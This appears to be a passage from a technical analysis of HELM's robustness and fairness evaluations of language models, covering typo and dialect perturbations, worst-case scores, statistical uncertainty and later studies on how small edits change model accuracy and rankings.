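The worked examples in the prompt add uncertainty that more test questions can't remove. Across HELM's three runs, the median gap between the best and worst run was under 3 points for 24 of 28 models. NaturalQuestions with a source passage was much less stable, with a median gap of 17 points. There, OpenAI's davinci model had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636. Their mean is 0.541, but three values are too few to estimate the spread well, so a conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.90. The drop caused by a perturbation is probably steadier, because the original and altered questions follow the same worked examples within each run. Analysts should therefore calculate the drop separately for each run before averaging.

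The robustness perturbation is also random, and a single altered copy of each question includes only one random set of misspellings and spaces. Repeating the test with new sets would show how much the scores depend on this randomness.

Ackerman and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping: they draw many new samples from the results, with replacement, and measure how much the score varies among them. For HELM's scores, each draw should keep all the versions of a question together, because the results on four versions of one question are not independent.

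HELM's overall rankings use the head-to-head win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons with other models, across all scenarios, in which it has the better score. A lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20.

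## What the tests found, and how far later work agrees

In HELM's 2022 results, the models that did best on the original questions usually did best on the altered ones too. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first of the 30 models for accuracy, robustness and fairness. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, ranked second for accuracy and fairness. A model from Anthropic with a tenth as many parameters ranked in the top three on all three. Liang and colleagues note that the OpenAI and Anthropic models had both received instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, and suggest that it brought broad benefits.

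On the nine question-answering scenarios, models typically scored 5 to 10 points lower for robustness and fairness than for accuracy. The drop varied more on other tasks. On IMDB's film reviews, text-davinci-002 lost less than a point on either measure. On the regular MS MARCO scenario, where models rank passages for a search query, the score of Cohere's xlarge model fell from 33.1 to 29.4 with the fairness swaps and to 25.3 with the robustness changes. In this scenario, the dialect swap put AAE words into the passages as well as the query. Liang and colleagues suggest that pairing AAE queries with SAE passages may be more realistic.

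### The largest drops

Some models lost far more than 10 points. The last column divides each drop by the model's standard accuracy.

| Model | Scenario | Changes | Standard accuracy | Worst-case score | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNLG v2 | NarrativeQA | Robustness | 72.6% | 38.9% | 46% |
| Cohere xlarge | HellaSwag | Fairness | 81.1% | 66% | 19% |
| text-davinci-002 | CivilComments | Fairness | 66.8% | 46.3% | 31% |
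| text-davinci-002 | RAFT | Fairness | 66.7% | 40.0% | 40% |
| OPT-175B | CivilComments, comments mentioning Black people | Robustness | 51.3% | 8.8% | 83% |
| OPT-175B | CivilComments, comments mentioning White people | Robustness | 50.8% | 24.3% | 52% |

TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but it lost 46 percent of its credit under the perturbations. Because answers can earn partial credit, this may not mean that 46 percent of its answers went wrong.

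On HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely ending to a passage, Cohere xlarge led TNLG v2 by 1.2 points on the original questions but trailed it by 1.8 points when the fairness test swapped words in them. With 1,000 questions, chance could produce either gap, so the reversal is only weak evidence that TNLG v2 handles the swaps better. Cohere xlarge's own 15-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but text-davinci-002 also lost 11 points, so the swaps seem to have hurt strong models in general.

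On RAFT, a collection of 11 small classification tasks, text-davinci-002 was, by contrast, the only model with a large fairness drop. If the swaps had made the questions unanswerable, other accurate models should have lost points too. The cause is therefore more likely something particular to text-davinci-002, such as how it responded to the prompts.

### Scores close to chance

The two OPT-175B results should be read differently because the model could barely do the task. In CivilComments, a model judges whether a comment is toxic, so guessing at random on each version separately would give a worst-case score of about 25 percent. OPT scored 24.3 percent on comments mentioning White people, which is no better than guessing.

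OPT's worst-case score of 8.8 percent on comments mentioning Black people is lower than guessing would produce. If half the comments are toxic, a model that calls every original toxic and every altered copy harmless is 50 percent accurate on each version. But it is never right on both versions of the same comment, so its worst-case score is zero. OPT probably did nearly the same, with its usual answer switching from one label to the other when the text had lowercase letters, misspellings or odd spacing.

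Liang and colleagues see the gap between the two groups as critical because automated moderation can silence already marginalized people. The scores suggest that OPT's answers depended more on spelling and spacing when a comment mentioned Black people. But OPT hardly recognized toxicity in either group, so the scores don't show that it was worse at recognizing toxicity in those comments.

The model text-davinci-002 had some skill at identifying toxic comments, with 66.8 percent accuracy. But its fairness score was 46.3 percent, lower than the roughly 50 percent a model would get by calling every comment toxic.

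### When the edit changes the answer

GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University, had the highest accuracy on IMDB and lost only 1.7 points under the automatic robustness changes. On the hand-edited contrast set, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 86.9 percent. It started too high for guessing to explain the drop, so it must have missed some of the words that reversed a review's meaning, unless the edited reviews contained errors. Liang and colleagues conclude that automatic changes may underestimate robustness problems, and this comparison supports that conclusion.

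The largest drops on contrast sets are less informative. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, had 55 percent accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions but a contrast-set score of 3.6 percent. OpenAI's babbage went from 52 to 8.6 percent on IMDB. Both models were close to chance on the originals, so the low scores may only mean that they gave nearly the same answer to everything. The BoolQ collection has only 70 original questions, so 3.6 percent is two or three of them at most.

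### Word swaps and real dialect

HELM uses the real tweets in TwitterAAE to measure how well a model predicts text, in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

$B$ is the length of the text in bytes, and $p$ is the probability the model gave each token $w_t$ after reading the tokens before it. A lower score is better. OPT-175B, the best model on the White-aligned tweets, scored 1.506 bits per byte on them and 2.114 on the AAE tweets. For 100 bytes of text, that is about 151 bits against 211, and each extra bit halves the probability the model gave the text. Every model scored above 2 bits per byte on the AAE tweets, and almost all scored below 1.9 on the White-aligned tweets.

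This measurement doesn't use questions with correct answers, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many more wrong answers an AAE speaker would get. The two sets of tweets also differ in subject matter, so some of the gap may come from topics or names that are harder to predict. But unlike the word swaps, it can detect a model's unfamiliarity with grammar such as "he be working".

The test on tweets also ranks the models differently. TNLG v2 and Anthropic's model were among the most accurate on the core scenarios, but they predicted the tweets less well than OPT, GPT-J and BigScience's BLOOM. A developer who chose a model by its fairness score could therefore get one that predicts real AAE less well.

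Tests on other unaltered texts found differences in accuracy by religion, which the swaps couldn't have found because HELM has no word list for religion. Anthropic's model was 62.8 percent accurate on CivilComments posts mentioning Christians and 54.7 percent accurate on those mentioning Muslims. Almost all the models were considerably less accurate on the posts mentioning Muslims.

### Did accuracy make the other scores redundant?

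Liang and colleagues found an extremely strong correlation among accuracy, robustness and fairness in every scenario. They believe this partly reflects how they chose to measure robustness and fairness. One reason is that a model's scores on these two measures can't exceed its standard accuracy.

The wide range of models matters too. Suppose the points that models lose have nothing to do with their accuracy. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across models and the losses have one of 3 points, the correlation between accuracy and the worst-case score is

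$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2+3^2}} \approx 0.99$$

Among leading models whose accuracy has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same losses give a correlation of 2/√(2² + 3²), or about 0.55. So a near-perfect correlation across 30 models of very different quality doesn't help much in choosing between two good ones. On IMDB, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was the second most accurate model, at 94.8 percent, but its robustness score of 91.2 percent put it outside the top ten.

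Models with higher fairness scores tended to show more of one kind of gender bias: they mentioned men and women more unevenly in the text they wrote. The average correlation was above 0.5.

Stanford nevertheless dropped the altered questions from its next general leaderboard. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *HELM Lite* that robustness and fairness, at least in the simple form HELM had measured, were "well correlated with accuracy". The new benchmark was meant to be light and to cover only capabilities, so it also cut the three runs per scenario to one and left safety to a separate project. Dropping the perturbations was a reasonable way to save money on a broad ranking, but the correlation is a poor reason to skip them when testing models for a particular use, because the candidates are likely to have similar accuracy.

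*VHELM* (2024), a version of HELM for models that take images as well as text, still puts typos into questions about pictures to test robustness and rewrites questions in AAE to test fairness. In its first results, OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to leading most of the leaderboards but did less well on robustness. Typos may not be the reason, because the robustness category also includes sketches, unusual images and misleading questions.

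### Newer models

Stanford CRFM has ruled out new evaluations on HELM's leaderboards, so evidence on newer models must come from other groups. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with six open-weight models. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, which HELM also uses. For each kind of change, the table shows how many points models lost under the most damaging version, averaged over the benchmarks.

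| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Characters added around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as those of much smaller models. These changes include deleting common words and running words together, which is harsher than HELM's core recipe. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2 percent. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. But when Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, although its overall accuracy improved.

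A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Any two models trading places counts as an altered ranking, so this need not conflict with HELM's strong correlation. The rank correlations are more useful because they measure how much the order changed. When the prompt included worked examples, as HELM's prompts do, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.95 to 0.96 with the original ranking. Swapping two neighbors in a list of six lowers the correlation to 0.94, so these mild changes barely changed the order. Adding quotation marks or newlines around the prompt changed it more, giving a correlation of 0.73.

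Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the wording of the questions:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the question. The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when a model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. For the ten yes/no questions that illustrated the worst-case score, the total variance is 0.16. The questions contribute 0.06 and the wording contributes 0.10, or 62.5 percent. In the study, wording's share was roughly half for most open-weight models and above 25 percent for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model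 answered each version only once and some answers may have varied by chance.

Accuracy did not reliably predict robustness in a study of 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) asked the models to identify what the user wanted in 500 requests to a voice assistant. Random typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 25.9 points among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on the original requests, at 71.8 percent, but fell 11.7 points with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell only 1.3 points from 62.4 percent, which put it 1 point ahead. The study used only one random set of typos, and the requests averaged about seven words, so a single typo could obscure much of the meaning. The typos were random character edits, which are closer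 to the optional keyboard typos in HELM's library than to the common misspellings in its core recipe.

The loss from lowercasing was exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models. This suggests that the requests were already in lowercase, in which case the result isn't evidence that models ignore capitals.

The losses were much smaller in French. For *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 4,200 sets of questions, each with an original, a lightly altered and a heavily altered version. They altered the questions by leaving out apostrophes, removing accents or adding keyboard typos. Six models from the Qwen and Gemma families lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points of accuracy on the heavily altered versions, in which typos affected about 10 percent of the words. Typos did the most harm, and larger models lost less accuracy within each family. The quality of the models' probabilities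 also declined, but larger models had no consistent advantage there.

Part of the difference from HELM's 5 to 10 points comes from the scoring. Yu and colleagues compared average accuracy before and after the changes, which lets gains offset losses, while HELM's worst-case score counts only the losses. The French questions also kept their capitals and normal spacing, both of which HELM's recipe changes along with the spelling. Combining changes can lower scores more than any single change does. In the Brittlebench study, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen 3 8B's MMLU score by up to about 45 percent.

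None of these three studies swapped dialect words, gender terms or names, so they can't show whether HELM's fairness results still hold. Testing models on the matched questions that AAE speakers wrote for Lin and colleagues would be a better way to find out than swapping words again.

### Why harmless edits can matter

Tokenization probably explains some of the sensitivity. A tokenizer may keep "already" as one familiar token but split "aready" into two or three unrelated pieces, and the model then has to recover the word from them.

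The evidence that tokenization makes models sensitive to small changes in a prompt is indirect. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points when Romanou and colleagues added characters around the prompt without removing any information from the question. Liang and colleagues found that one prompt format gave Anthropic's model 67.3 percent accuracy on NaturalQuestions with a source passage but cut BLOOM's from about 60 to 8.5 percent. They suspected that some formats interacted badly with the models' different tokenizers. But quotation marks and newlines also indicate what kind of text a prompt contains, so a change in format can affect accuracy for other reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep the text the same and change only how the software divides it into tokens.

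Extra tokens could also have lowered HELM's scores by leaving room for fewer worked examples. HELM includes fewer than five when a prompt is too long for the model, and in nearly every scenario models did clearly better with one example than with none. NarrativeQA's passages are already long, and tripling some of the spaces adds more tokens. TNLG v2 may therefore have seen fewer examples with the altered questions, which would account for some of its 34-point drop. Readers can check this in the exact prompts, which HELM publishes.
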